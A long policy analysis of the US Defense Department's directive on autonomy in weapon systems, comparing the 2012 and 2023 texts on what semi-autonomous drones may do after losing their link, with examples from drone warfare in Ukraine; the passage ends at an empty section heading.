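Readers have disagreed about which requirements could be waived. Human Rights Watch thought the waiver applied to many of the testing and training requirements. The Congressional Research Service (2019) took it to cover the senior review itself, and Scharre later described it as an escape clause from the whole approval process. The wording favors this broader reading, because the section that the deputy secretary could waive began by requiring the three approvals. But all three officials had to request the waiver together, and one who opposed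 a weapon could refuse to sign, so the waiver was better suited to saving time than to overruling an objection.

Human Rights Watch nevertheless described the policy on fully autonomous weapons as "in effect a moratorium" with possible waivers. A Defense Department spokesman told Mark Gubrud that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything", according to Gubrud's article *US killer robot policy* for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). The directive's expiry date had encouraged the misunderstanding, because some readers thought it meant a ten-year pause. According to Lawfare, such dates were routine in Pentagon directives, and the mistake helped bring about the international campaign Stop Killer Robots.

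The Army colonel made a similar mistake in 2021, and Horowitz (2025) complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and others still often made it. The lost-communications clause was about as close as the 2012 text came to requiring a human in the loop, and it applied only to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. The misreading could still have acted as a ban if it discouraged program managers from proposing anything that needed the three signatures. The Congressional Research Service reported that no weapon had gone through the senior review by March 2019, but it said this was because the United States was not developing lethal autonomous weapons.

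### How the text came about

According to Gubrud's article, the Pentagon brought together a group of officers and civilians in the spring of 2011 to work out a policy. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), another paper for the Geneva talks, describes how the group examined the department's past uses of autonomy in weapons, the lessons it had learned, and likely future uses. Scharre led the group, and Ashton Carter signed the directive on 21 November 2012.

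The drafters faced pressure both for and against autonomous weapons. Gubrud recounts that in 2003 senior lawyers from the Navy and the Pentagon told a Navy scientist, John Canning, that they did not expect to ever approve autonomous weapons, because robots could not tell civilians from combatants. Canning then proposed weapons with an adjustable level of autonomy, which would normally request instructions from a human but could act alone in some circumstances. In 2001 T. K. Adams, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, had already argued that an enemy could disrupt the links to remotely operated weapons and that full autonomy would be needed as a fallback.

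By 2012 the Pentagon's own advisers were among those pressing for more autonomy. That summer the Defense Science Board urged the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", in a report Carter had commissioned in his previous post, as the Federation of American Scientists noted when the directive came out.

The lost-communications clause restricted Adams's fallback, in which a drone switched to choosing its own targets when its link failed. Anyone who wanted such a drone could not use the ordinary route and had to persuade three senior officials. The directive's opening paragraph explains this caution by saying that its guidelines were meant to make failures that could cause unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. Unintended engagements included harm to civilians beyond what the law of war or the commander's intent allowed. A weapon that began to choose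 targets because its link had failed would have been making the hardest decisions when nobody could correct it.

Scharre said in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019) that the directive set out how the department should review autonomous weapons but did not settle its overall policy on autonomy and human control.

The directive's only amendment before 2023 left the clause unchanged. The Department of Defense issued this amendment, Change 1, on 8 May 2017 and described it as an administrative update of titles and references. Change 1 also removed the directive's expiry date.

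### Gubrud's objection

Gubrud (2015) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the directive's real loophole was its semi-autonomous category, which did not require the senior review that critics had focused on for autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon could seek, detect, identify, prioritize and attack targets, so long as a human had selected them. But the directive did not explain what selecting involved. An operator might specify a target by name, location, type or behavior, and might do so before the weapon had begun to search. In that case, Gubrud argued, the operator could send a "semi-autonomous" weapon on a hunting mission.

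Gubrud's example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which Lockheed Martin was then developing. A company video showed it steering around unexpected threats, searching for an enemy fleet, picking out one ship and planning its final approach, all without contact with a human. Gubrud asked officials in December 2013 whether this was an autonomous weapon and got no answer. John Markoff of the *New York Times* later confirmed that the Pentagon classed the missile as semi-autonomous.

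Scharre and Horowitz had replied to an earlier version of the argument in February 2015. They argued that a homing weapon launched at a chosen target differs in kind from one that searches a wide area for anything of a certain type. They began with the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 meters and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews fired it at a ship they had already found, rather than into empty sea in the hope that it would find something.

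Scharre and Horowitz classed the American HARM missile as semi-autonomous and the Israeli Harpy as autonomous, though both attack radars and the Harpy's sensor might be no more sophisticated. By their figures, the HARM stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so it is useless unless its crew knows of a particular radar to attack, while the Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours and look for one. They added that if having a seeker made a weapon autonomous, autonomous weapons had existed for some seventy years and the debate was "a lot of fuss for nothing". They proposed tightening the definition so that a semi-autonomous weapon would engage only targets that a human "has decided" are to be engaged.

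Gubrud answered that the new wording clarified very little, and that the controversy was about the future. He had a point about the missile. Short flight times and narrow fields of view hold the HARM to the target its operator chose, but such limits constrain a weapon much less if it can travel a long way and search when it arrives. Whether that weapon is semi-autonomous then depends on the orders its users give it. Scharre and Horowitz accepted this when they wrote that one must consider a weapon's intended use as well as its seeker. Their distinction is sound, but the 2012 text did not state it clearly enough to settle the difficult cases.

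The lost-communications clause had the same weakness because it also relied on the word "select." If an operator could "select" a target by loading a description of it, a drone that lost its link and then hunted for anything matching the description would have complied. Gubrud overstated his case when he wrote that the certification requirement did not apply to any semi-autonomous weapon, since those that did not meet the clause needed the three approvals. The clause also partly addressed his worry that a weapon needing only a human "Go" could easily be changed to work without it, because commanders could not make that change without approval. But this was a legal barrier, and the change itself would still have been easy.

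Gubrud proposed calling any weapon autonomous once it operates without further human intervention, and exempting particular existing types from a ban by name. Weapons that still needed a human signal would require a deliberate decision by an accountable operator at each step, including whenever software interpreted sensor data as showing a previously selected target. Under that rule, the drone whose truck had gone under the bridge would have had to break off its attack, because nobody could have confirmed which truck came out.

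## What happened to that requirement in the 2023 revision?

The Department of Defense dropped the lost-communications clause when it replaced the 2012 text on 25 January 2023. It rewrote the preceding sentence, which allowed the military to use semi-autonomous weapons, as an exemption from senior review in paragraph 1.2.d.(1), but wrote no substitute for the clause. The word "communications" appears only twice in the new policy and its glossary, once in the title of a Joint Staff office and once in the list of things that can cause a weapon to fail.

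Several other provisions now affect what a drone may attack after losing its link. The differences that matter most here are these:

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on a drone that loses its link | Designers must prevent it from selecting and engaging new targets | No separate rule |
| Semi-autonomous weapons that skip senior review | All, except those on unmanned platforms that break the lost-communications clause | Those with no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons |
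| Limits on each attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group; a type of target does not count |
| Supervised autonomous weapons that skip senior review | Those defending crewed bases and platforms | Also those defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Who can ask for a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |

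### How officials and critics described the changes

The Pentagon presented the revision as minor. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), a department news story, reported that the core of the directive had not changed and quoted an official who called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Michael Horowitz told reporters the same day that it was "not a major policy change" and that it left the approval requirements unchanged, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. Outside readers broadly agreed. Kahn's *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) found the new version clearer but not very different in substance, and Human Rights Watch wrote that it revised the original policy without radically changing it.

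None of these accounts mentions the lost-communications clause. Scharre annotated the new text paragraph by paragraph, but he covered only the most significant changes and linked to a side-by-side comparison for the rest. He discusses the new words about autonomous modes in paragraph 1.2.d.(1) but not the sentence that used to follow. Human Rights Watch objected that the drafters had cut several references to "control", including one to losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties. An official told the group that the drafters made these cuts for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how "control" differed from "judgment".

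A scholarly article on the main changes, *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, does not discuss the clause either. It quotes Horowitz saying at a public event in February 2023 that every change answered at least one question about the original directive. If he meant deletions too, someone had asked about the clause. That would not be surprising, since the 2012 text left open how degraded a link had to be and what counted as selecting a target. Others may have discussed the deletion, but these accounts do not explain it, and the wording of the two texts supports two different interpretations.

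### How the new text treats a drone that hunts

Suppose the maker of the drone watching two trucks programs it to find and attack other trucks if the link drops. Under the 2023 text, this fallback is enough to require a senior review.

Paragraph 1.2.d.(1) exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the review only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Hunting for trucks without an operator is such a mode, even if the drone enters it only when an enemy jams the link. Paragraph 1.2.c expressly requires the review for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the drone before development, along with the under secretary for research and engineering, and again before fielding, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.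 The remaining exemptions would not apply to the drone, because they cover supervised weapons used for defense and weapons that use non-lethal force against equipment.

The same is true if a software update adds the fallback to an existing drone. Kahn pointed out that a weapon needs the review when a modification makes it autonomous, even if the military has used the original for years. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Jamming is a countermeasure, so an approval that assumed little jamming might not cover the same weapon in a war with heavy jamming.

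The Department of Defense also told its acquisition officials to make programs document, before development and again before fielding, why a weapon does not need the review. Scharre compared this to creating a box to check, which the 2012 process had lacked. Commanders still need approval to take a weapon outside the exemptions, so the barrier against changing a drone's software in the field remains.

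The review is now somewhat easier to bypass in an emergency. The deputy secretary of defense can still waive it, and Scharre noticed that the drafters had changed an "and" to an "or" in the list of officials who can request a waiver, so in theory one of them can now do so alone. The 2023 text also explicitly applies the waiver to the approvals in paragraph 1.2.c, which settles the old disagreement about its scope. It no longer lists the legal review as something the deputy secretary cannot waive, but a separate paragraph that the waiver does not cover requires the services to conduct legal reviews of the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons they buy or modify.

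### Was the clause redundant?

One interpretation is that the drafters removed the sentence because they no longer needed it. A weapon that picks new targets after losing its link is autonomous by definition, so it needs a senior review even without a special rule for semi-autonomous weapons.

This argument would have been weaker in 2012, when only the clause prevented a program office from passing off such an attack as a rare backup. In the 2023 revision, the wording about modes of operation prevents this, because it also covers backup modes.

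Another change in the wording supports the same interpretation. The 2012 review guidelines covered "certain autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems", and the only semi-autonomous weapons that required review were those that broke the lost-communications clause. The 2023 guidelines cover only autonomous weapons. If the drafters had come to regard any weapon that broke the clause as autonomous, no semi-autonomous weapons would have been left to review, and they could have deleted both the clause and the words "or semi-autonomous" for that reason. The deletions are consistent with this reasoning but do not prove that the drafters followed it.

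The 2023 rule about modes is also broader than the 2012 clause. The clause covered only unmanned platforms, while the rule applies equally to a missile on a crewed fighter. The rule also doesn't depend on the state of the link, so an autonomous mode triggers the review whether a jammer, a timer or an operator's switch turns it on. Under the 2012 text, somebody had to decide whether communications were degraded, and the crews in both 2016 Predator crashes misjudged the state of theirs.

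The drafters also strengthened the requirement that a weapon finish an attack in time, stop, or get further instructions. Paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) now requires weapons to complete their engagements within a geographic area as well as a timeframe, in line with what commanders and operators intend. According to Scharre, this means the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. If the truck leaves the area its operator intended, the drone has to stop pursuing it or get further instructions.

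A one-word change in the same paragraph matters more for a drone without a link. The 2012 version required a weapon that could not finish an engagement in time to end it or "seek" operator input before continuing. The 2023 version replaced "seek" with "obtain". A disconnected drone can seek input by transmitting a request that nobody receives, but it cannot obtain any, so under the 2023 wording it has to end the engagement.

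The new duty has its own weaknesses. Scharre noted that testing, training and doctrine once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way and now have to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do, which is a softer requirement. The people who use the weapon also set its limits on time and area. If a commander intends a drone to hunt across a whole province for six hours, the duty to stop would not apply until the drone exceeded that time or left that area.

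*Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* raises a more unusual objection, about the change from "human operator" in the 2012 text to "operator" in the new one. The glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon, but the article points out that in American law a "person" can be a company, and a company might make its decisions through AI. If so, a drone could in principle get its instructions from another machine, and losing its link to a human would matter much less. This interpretation is strained. Scharre took the definition to mean there was "no need to worry about bots controlling bots", and commanders and operators must still be able to exercise human judgment over the use of force. Still, the drafters could have avoided the question by keeping the word "human".

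### A weapon that can hunt but is not meant to

The other interpretation is that the department replaced a design requirement that engineers could test with a question about intentions. Under the 2012 clause, a test team could cut the link, put a vehicle that nobody had selected in front of the drone, and see whether the drone attacked it. The 2023 text instead requires officials to decide whether the drone has a mode in which somebody intends it to work autonomously.

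Intentions also mattered under the 2012 directive, but for semi-autonomous weapons on drones, the clause added a condition on what the machine would do, regardless of what its owners intended.

This matters because the directive's two main definitions overlap. A weapon counts as autonomous because of what it "can" do, and as semi-autonomous because of what it is "intended" to do. A drone that can select and attack targets by itself, but whose owners intend to keep an operator in charge, fits both. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, written in 2026 after the White House had ordered another update, points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but militaries field them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. Its example is the Altius, a drone by the American company Anduril, which it says can carry out a whole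 mission by itself, although an operator reportedly still makes the final decision to attack.

Scharre thinks any weapon with an autonomous mode, including such a drone, needs a senior review, which fits paragraph 1.2.c. The flow chart that the Department of Defense added to help programs decide whether they need one is more lenient. It lets a program skip the review if the weapon is "only intended to be used as" a semi-autonomous one. An office in a hurry could rely on the chart, write down that it does not intend to use the autonomous functions, and proceed through ordinary acquisition. The service would make that decision itself, and the new working group on autonomous weapons advises it only if asked.

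If such a drone then lost its link, the 2012 clause would have required its design to prevent it from attacking new targets. Under the 2023 text, that protection depends on whether somebody classified the drone correctly years earlier. By 2023 the clause was redundant for drones openly built to hunt for targets if they lose their link, but not for drones with a dormant ability to hunt.

Mistakes raise a similar problem. Suppose the disconnected drone mistakes a similar truck for the selected one and attacks it. Nobody intended the drone to choose a new target, so it has no autonomous mode and needs no review. The 2023 text treats the attack as a failure, and designers have to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. But a new sentence in the glossary defines minimizing as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while accomplishing the mission, not as achieving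 the lowest possible risk by "never engaging targets".

Human Rights Watch responded to this sentence by saying that never engaging targets might be right for a weapon that operates without meaningful human control or targets people. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* defends the change because no weapon is free of failures. It argues that the law of war generally excuses honest and reasonable accidents, so a policy that allows only an acceptable level of them is stricter than the law. Whether it is depends on the level, which the directive doesn't give, though it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

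The 2012 clause gave designers a reason to make a drone hold its fire when it had lost its link and was uncertain of its target. Engineers who want that behavior today can no longer cite a rule about lost links, while colleagues who want the drone to fire can cite the glossary. The clause could not have ruled out errors such as confusing two trucks, and testers would have had to tolerate some error under either version of the directive.

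Tests should still expose the problem. Weapons have to work as expected against adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", a phrase added in 2023, and any serious test of a drone against such an adversary would include jamming. Testers would see what the drone did, but unless the program had written its own requirement, they would have to judge the result against the commander's intentions and an acceptable level of risk.

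### Jamming as a reason to revise

Horowitz's later comments suggest that officials were thinking about lost links when they revised the directive. In CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), he mentioned jamming and electronic warfare in Ukraine while explaining why the 2012 text needed an update, and said that autonomy was one way for a military to deal with them. He agreed when his interviewer, Gregory Allen, suggested that a remotely piloted weapon with a jammed link is either useless or autonomous.

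Both versions of the directive allow a drone that loses its link to finish attacking the target its operator has selected. Such a drone is neither useless nor an autonomous weapon, so Allen's choice between the two leaves out a third possibility.

In the same conversation, Horowitz described the revision as mostly a matter of good governance. He said people outside the department thought it might be "building killer robots in the basement", while some people inside thought the directive banned autonomous weapons. He repeated this explanation in 2025 and added that the war in Ukraine had shown why militaries needed AI-enabled weapons, since electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted ones. The sentence that forbade designers to let a disconnected drone choose targets could easily have encouraged the belief in a ban, which may be one reason it was removed. But Horowitz did not say so, and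 the texts fit just as well with the simpler explanation that the new rule about modes had replaced it.

Horowitz also gave an example of how the policy can allow a weapon with no communications link. An operator launches a missile where communications are impossible. The missile turns on its seeker, uses image-recognition software to look for a target, and attacks, and nobody can overrule it. In his view, people have still exercised judgment, because a commander authorized the use of force and an operator decided to launch. If the missile looked for any aircraft of a certain type, it would be an autonomous weapon and would need the senior review. If it passed, losing contact would not breach the policy, because the required judgment came before the launch.

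*Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* identifies a risk in judging a weapon in advance like this. Before development, the reviewing officials check that the design allows for human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes", but somebody might later use the weapon in a way they had not envisioned. The directive partly addresses this risk by requiring commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with the weapons' testing and approval. That protection works only if the approval was specific about jamming.

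### When a target group scatters

The 2023 text is clearly stricter about disconnected weapons on one point. It closes much of the loophole Gubrud had described, in which an operator "selects" targets by loading a description of them. A specific target group must now be discrete, so a drone that attacks every tank of a certain model in an area is an autonomous weapon, whatever description its operator loaded before takeoff.

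The definition works well until the group moves. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. According to the article, it is unclear whether the drones can then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Just Security writes that the search would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original decision, and that it would be hard to say whether the commander was responsible for an unlawful attack that followed.

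A working link would make this much easier, because an operator could look at each tank and decide. Without one, the software has to infer which tanks were in the formation, and a tank that was never part of it may look identical. The required limits on time and area help only a little, since the scattered tanks may all be inside the area. The 2012 clause would have had the same problem, because it did not specify when a group stopped being the one the operator had selected.

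The Department of Defense also changed its definition of target selection, from the "determination" that a target is to be engaged to the "identification" of a target for engagement. The change may not help here. Semi-autonomous weapons are allowed to identify potential targets by themselves, so the new wording describes selection as something software already does, while the old wording suggested a decision. The operator must still control the decision to select, which limits the effect of the change, but a drone sorting through scattered tanks is identifying targets in the ordinary sense of the word.

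### Supervision without a link

The clause never covered supervised autonomous weapons, for which the 2023 revision made a larger practical difference. The 2012 exemption from senior review covered only the defense of crewed bases and platforms, which, as Scharre explains, kept people next to the weapon. The new text allows networked defense, in which the weapon and the people it protects are in different places. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, as long as the weapons attack only equipment. The department can now put a defensive system like Aegis on an uncrewed ship without senior review.

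The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is oddly broad. Scharre noticed that it lacks the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks that applies to the defense of crewed platforms. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. His example was a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fight, provided that it did not target people, though the article observes that tanks usually have people in them.

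The supervisor of an uncrewed vehicle needs a link to see what its weapon is doing. Breaking Defense concluded that the weapon may still fire if the network fails, the remote operator cannot see or give orders, and no supervisor is on site. This could save lives if an enemy jammed the network just before a missile attack, but it could kill people if the system fired by mistake, as Patriot air defense launchers did in 2003.

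The glossary gives some support to a stricter answer. Operators must be able to stop a supervised weapon before it does unacceptable damage, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the Department of Defense counts jamming as a cause of failure. Together, these definitions imply that operators must still be able to stop the weapon during jamming. On that reading, a weapon that operators can stop only with a radio signal an enemy can block would not be operator-supervised and would lose its exemption from the review.

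That is probably the best reading of the definitions, but a program office could dispute it. The office could argue that the weapon's designers provided a way to intervene and that enemy interference does not change the design. It could also argue that tight limits on area, time and ammunition would keep the damage acceptable until the link returned. The directive does not rule out these arguments, and an office that accepted them would not have to put them to the senior reviewers.

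An uncrewed patrol boat might carry a gun that fires automatically at approaching vessels while a sailor supervises it from a ship 30 miles away. Suppose an enemy jams the link and a fast boat approaches. If the gun is designed to hold its fire without a supervisor, the enemy can disable it with a jammer. A gun that keeps operating may fire on a fishing crew, since a boat counts as equipment even with people aboard. The 2012 text required three senior officials to consider this case before anyone built the gun, while the 2023 text lets the service decide alone, provided that it records why the weapon counts as supervised.

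## What do jamming-resistant weapons do when the link is cut?

A Reaper that loses its link flies home to land. Most drones in the war in Ukraine are much cheaper and crash into their targets, so they don't need to return. The most common kind is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot steers by watching the picture from its camera. Both armies jam these drones heavily. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in mid-2026, describes most uncrewed systems without a link as "scrap that falls out of the sky or drifts off course".

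Engineers have several ways to do better than that. The table orders them by how much they leave to the machine.

| Behavior without a link | Left to the machine | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return or loiter | Flying | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Continue to a fixed point | Flying and navigating | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Keep homing on a locked object | Following the object in the picture | Semi-autonomous; the lost-communications clause allowed it | Semi-autonomous |
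| Find a preselected group again | Judging which objects belong to the group | Semi-autonomous, but "group" had no definition | Semi-autonomous if the group is discrete |
| Search an area for a type of target | Choosing which objects to attack | Autonomous, though the wording left room for dispute | Autonomous |

Each classification covers only one behavior, so a weapon with a separate hunting mode would still be autonomous. For Ukrainian, Russian and other foreign weapons, the table shows only how the Pentagon would probably class them.

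### Flying home or flying on

The U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft meant to accompany piloted fighters, are at the cautious end of the scale for now. In 2025 Horowitz described them as designed to fly themselves while a human pilot flying with them oversees the use of force. If the link to that pilot failed, the aircraft could stay in the air, but nobody could authorize a shot. Programmers could have it return home, circle or keep to its planned route, all of which both texts allow. Because the pilot is close by, an enemy needs a stronger jammer to drown out the signal than if the pilot were far away.

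A drone can also fly on until it has passed the jammer. CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how this works in the VGI-9, a targeting system that Ukrainian manufacturers install in FPV drones. The pilot's screen shows the ratio of signal to background noise. When it falls towards zero, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction. If the jamming covers only a limited zone, the drone comes out on the far side without having attacked anything, and the pilot takes over again.

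Long-range strike drones have to fly for much longer after the link is cut. According to CSIS, Ukrainian drones must cross a strip of jammers about 60 kilometers wide along the border, usually on routes of more than 1,000 waypoints. The jammers also block satellite navigation, so an onboard computer works out the drone's position by comparing what its sensors detect with stored satellite and terrain data. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) gives an official Ukrainian account, in which the cameras look for roads, rivers and the contours of the land.

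If such a drone ends its flight at a point that a person chose on a map, both texts would treat it as semi-autonomous. This method suits fixed targets such as refineries and buildings, but a truck may have driven away by the time the drone arrives, and the drone will hit whatever is there instead.

In early 2025, human pilots still steered some of these drones during the last part of the flight. These included the Lyutyi, which CSIS credits with up to 80 percent of successful Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil refineries. One operator received a 15- to 20-page plan for each mission and steered the final approach to a target more than 1,250 kilometers away. Officials declined to explain how they kept a link over that distance. By June 2026, the official account described long-range drones whose computers take over from manual guidance for the final approach.

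### How an image lock works

Terminal guidance is the onboard steering that takes a weapon to its target over the last part of its flight. On small drones it usually relies on an image lock. The pilot marks an object in the video, and the software stores what it looks like. In each new frame, the software finds the patch that matches best and steers towards it. After that, the drone doesn't need to know its position on the map or to send or receive anything.

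The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law builds this function into a module that consists of a camera and a small computer board and costs about $50 to $100. In a demonstration for CSIS, a pilot found a moving truck in a magnified part of the picture and flipped one switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took control. One algorithm followed the truck, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline as it moved.

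With the VGI-9, the pilot also finds the target and starts the lock. The pilot can still nudge the drone with the control stick while the link holds, for example towards the thinnest armor on a tank. If the link fails, the drone continues alone. CSIS reports that the system can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometers per hour.

The lock works well against one common kind of jammer. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 meters. CSIS found that the range of target recognition had improved from about 300 meters to an average of one kilometer in combat, and up to two kilometers in ideal conditions. A pilot can therefore lock the target before the drone reaches the jammed zone. At 100 kilometers per hour, a drone crosses the last 300 meters in about eleven seconds, during which nobody can call off the attack. If the pilot locked the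 target from one kilometer and the link failed immediately, that period would be about 36 seconds.

Image lock helps less against powerful jammers that cover a large area, because they may cut the link before the pilot has found a target to lock onto. Image lock is still useful when there is no jamming. Hills and buildings often block the signal as a drone descends, and signal delays of two to three seconds make it hard to hit a moving vehicle under manual control.

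Both texts explicitly count terminal guidance towards a selected target as a semi-autonomous function. That classification depends on the pilot having chosen the target, which the equipment doesn't guarantee. Another Ukrainian kit, ZIR, detects targets by itself and locks onto them from one kilometer away. A drone using it is semi-autonomous if a pilot confirms each target before the attack, but autonomous if the software attacks without waiting for a pilot.

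### The Switchblade 600

The American company AeroVironment makes the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, or small missile that can circle over an area before its operator directs it at a target. It destroys itself in the attack. ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), which carries the maker's announcement, says it can fly up to 50 miles, circle several times so the crew can confirm the target, and attack what the operator taps on a tablet. The operator can pilot it by hand or let it fly itself. Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* adds that a person must take part in arming it.

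According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after the data link failed. In practice, operators mostly steered the munition themselves and gave up control only for the final dive. Like the Ukrainian image locks, those versions were therefore semi-autonomous weapons that met the 2012 clause.

The Switchblade's main safeguard for civilians is that the operator can "wave off" the munition if bystanders appear near the target, then send it back to the same target or another. If the link fails, the munition can still complete its attack, but the operator can't wave it off.

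The newer Block 2 version has more software on board. AeroVironment's datasheet, *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025), lists a graphics processor and target recognition that can "autonomously detect and classify" vehicles, aircraft and vessels. The company's web page of the same title adds people to that list. It calls the function both "Automatic Target Recognition" and "Aided Target Recognition", and says the electronics enable the munition to "detect, classify, and engage" targets.

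The difference in wording matters for the directive because "aided" recognition leaves the choice of target to an operator and "automatic" recognition may not. AeroVironment stresses that Block 2 has a jam-resistant radio network to keep the link and encrypted GPS for navigation. Neither the datasheet nor the web page covers what the munition does if the link fails before the operator has chosen a target. It might, for example, dive into empty ground or circle until its battery runs out after about 50 minutes.

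### How a lock fails

The simplest failure is a lost lock. The target drives behind a building, smoke covers it, or the drone turns so sharply that the target leaves the camera's view. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group that follows the war, reports that Russia's Lancet-3 loitering munition had this problem in late 2023 and early 2024. In combat footage from January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked onto an armored vehicle and then veered away at the last minute.

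If a drone loses its lock on a target, a pilot with a working link can lock on again. Without a link, the drone does what its designer chose in advance. It might continue to the last place it saw the target, abandon the attack and crash, or search for the target again. Searching moves the weapon up the scale from following an object to finding one. A brief search for the same truck probably fits the operator's intention, but at some point the drone is looking for any truck that resembles it, and the 2023 directive's duty to stop or obtain input would apply.

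Decoys cause a different problem. Both armies use inflatable tanks and false artillery. If a pilot locks onto an inflatable tank and the link is then cut, a working lock will guide the drone into the decoy. With a link, the pilot might notice the mistake as the picture gets larger and steer away. In its study, CSIS credits AI software with seeing through decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but also lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing difficulties for target recognition. Ukrainian developers retrain their models repeatedly as the decoys change.

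The drone can also follow the wrong object. If two similar trucks pass each other, the best match in the next frame may be the other truck. Rain, fog, snow and darkness make such errors more likely because they hide the details that distinguish one vehicle from another. Even with a correct lock, operators expect the drone to hit only within a "reasonable radius", which is often enough to damage a tank but not to destroy it. ZIR's makers put its precision at about 90 centimeters.

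### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

The most detailed figures come from the CSIS study, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Frontline operators told its researchers that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones had a success rate of only 10 to 15 percent, and that highly skilled pilots reached 30 to 50 percent. The study puts the success rate at about 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and about 70 to 80 percent with it.

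CSIS summarizes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, but its own ranges imply an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times. The summary matches those ranges only if unguided drones hit a fifth of the time. Compared with a highly skilled pilot, the improvement would be 1.4 to 2.7 times. The study also found that units needed one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. That fits the percentages, since a unit needs about eight drones per hit if one in eight hits.

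None of this comes from a controlled test, and some of the people CSIS interviewed make or sell the equipment. The two rates may also count different things. Many missions fail before the pilot has found a target, because the drone breaks, gets lost or meets a strong jammer, and terminal guidance can't prevent those failures. If the higher rate covers only drones that locked onto a target, it exaggerates the benefit.

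Breaking Defense (2025) also reported that guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit their targets, but this is probably the same estimate, since the article drew on CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar. She expected Ukraine to aim for AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, up from 0.5 percent, or about 10,000 drones, in 2024.

Later reports support the direction of the change but don't give comparable numbers. According to the 2026 newsletter Trench Art, AI targeting came into large-scale use on FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, and has largely solved Ukraine's jamming problem. In May 2026, Litnarovych, in *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets*, relayed a report that Ukrainian drones use machine vision over the final several hundred meters. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*,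 a pilot with the call sign Mex described a hit at about 20 kilometers on what appeared to be a Russian tank. Without the extra guidance, he said, "we wouldn’t have reached it".

Defenses have improved as well. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's program for new defense technology, said that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*. Hit rates from this war therefore go out of date quickly. AeroVironment's datasheet for the Switchblade gives its range, speed and endurance but no hit rate.

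### Keeping the link with a cable

Some drones avoid radio by unreeling a thin optical fiber as they fly. The fiber carries video and commands as light, which radio jammers can't disrupt. The Institute for the Study of War found that Russia and Ukraine both ran into difficulties with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to producing fiber-optic drones in large numbers instead. The U.S. Army War College's online journal War Room (2025) noted that countermeasures were already in development. The fiber also limits the drone's range and can snag or break, which leaves the drone with a lost link like any other.

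The directive excludes munitions guided by hand, including wire-guided and laser-guided ones. A one-way drone that a pilot steers through a fiber all the way to the target would probably count as such a munition and fall outside the directive. If its maker added an image lock in case the fiber broke, the drone would no longer depend on hand guidance alone, and it would be doubtful whether the exclusion still applied.

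### Finding a group again

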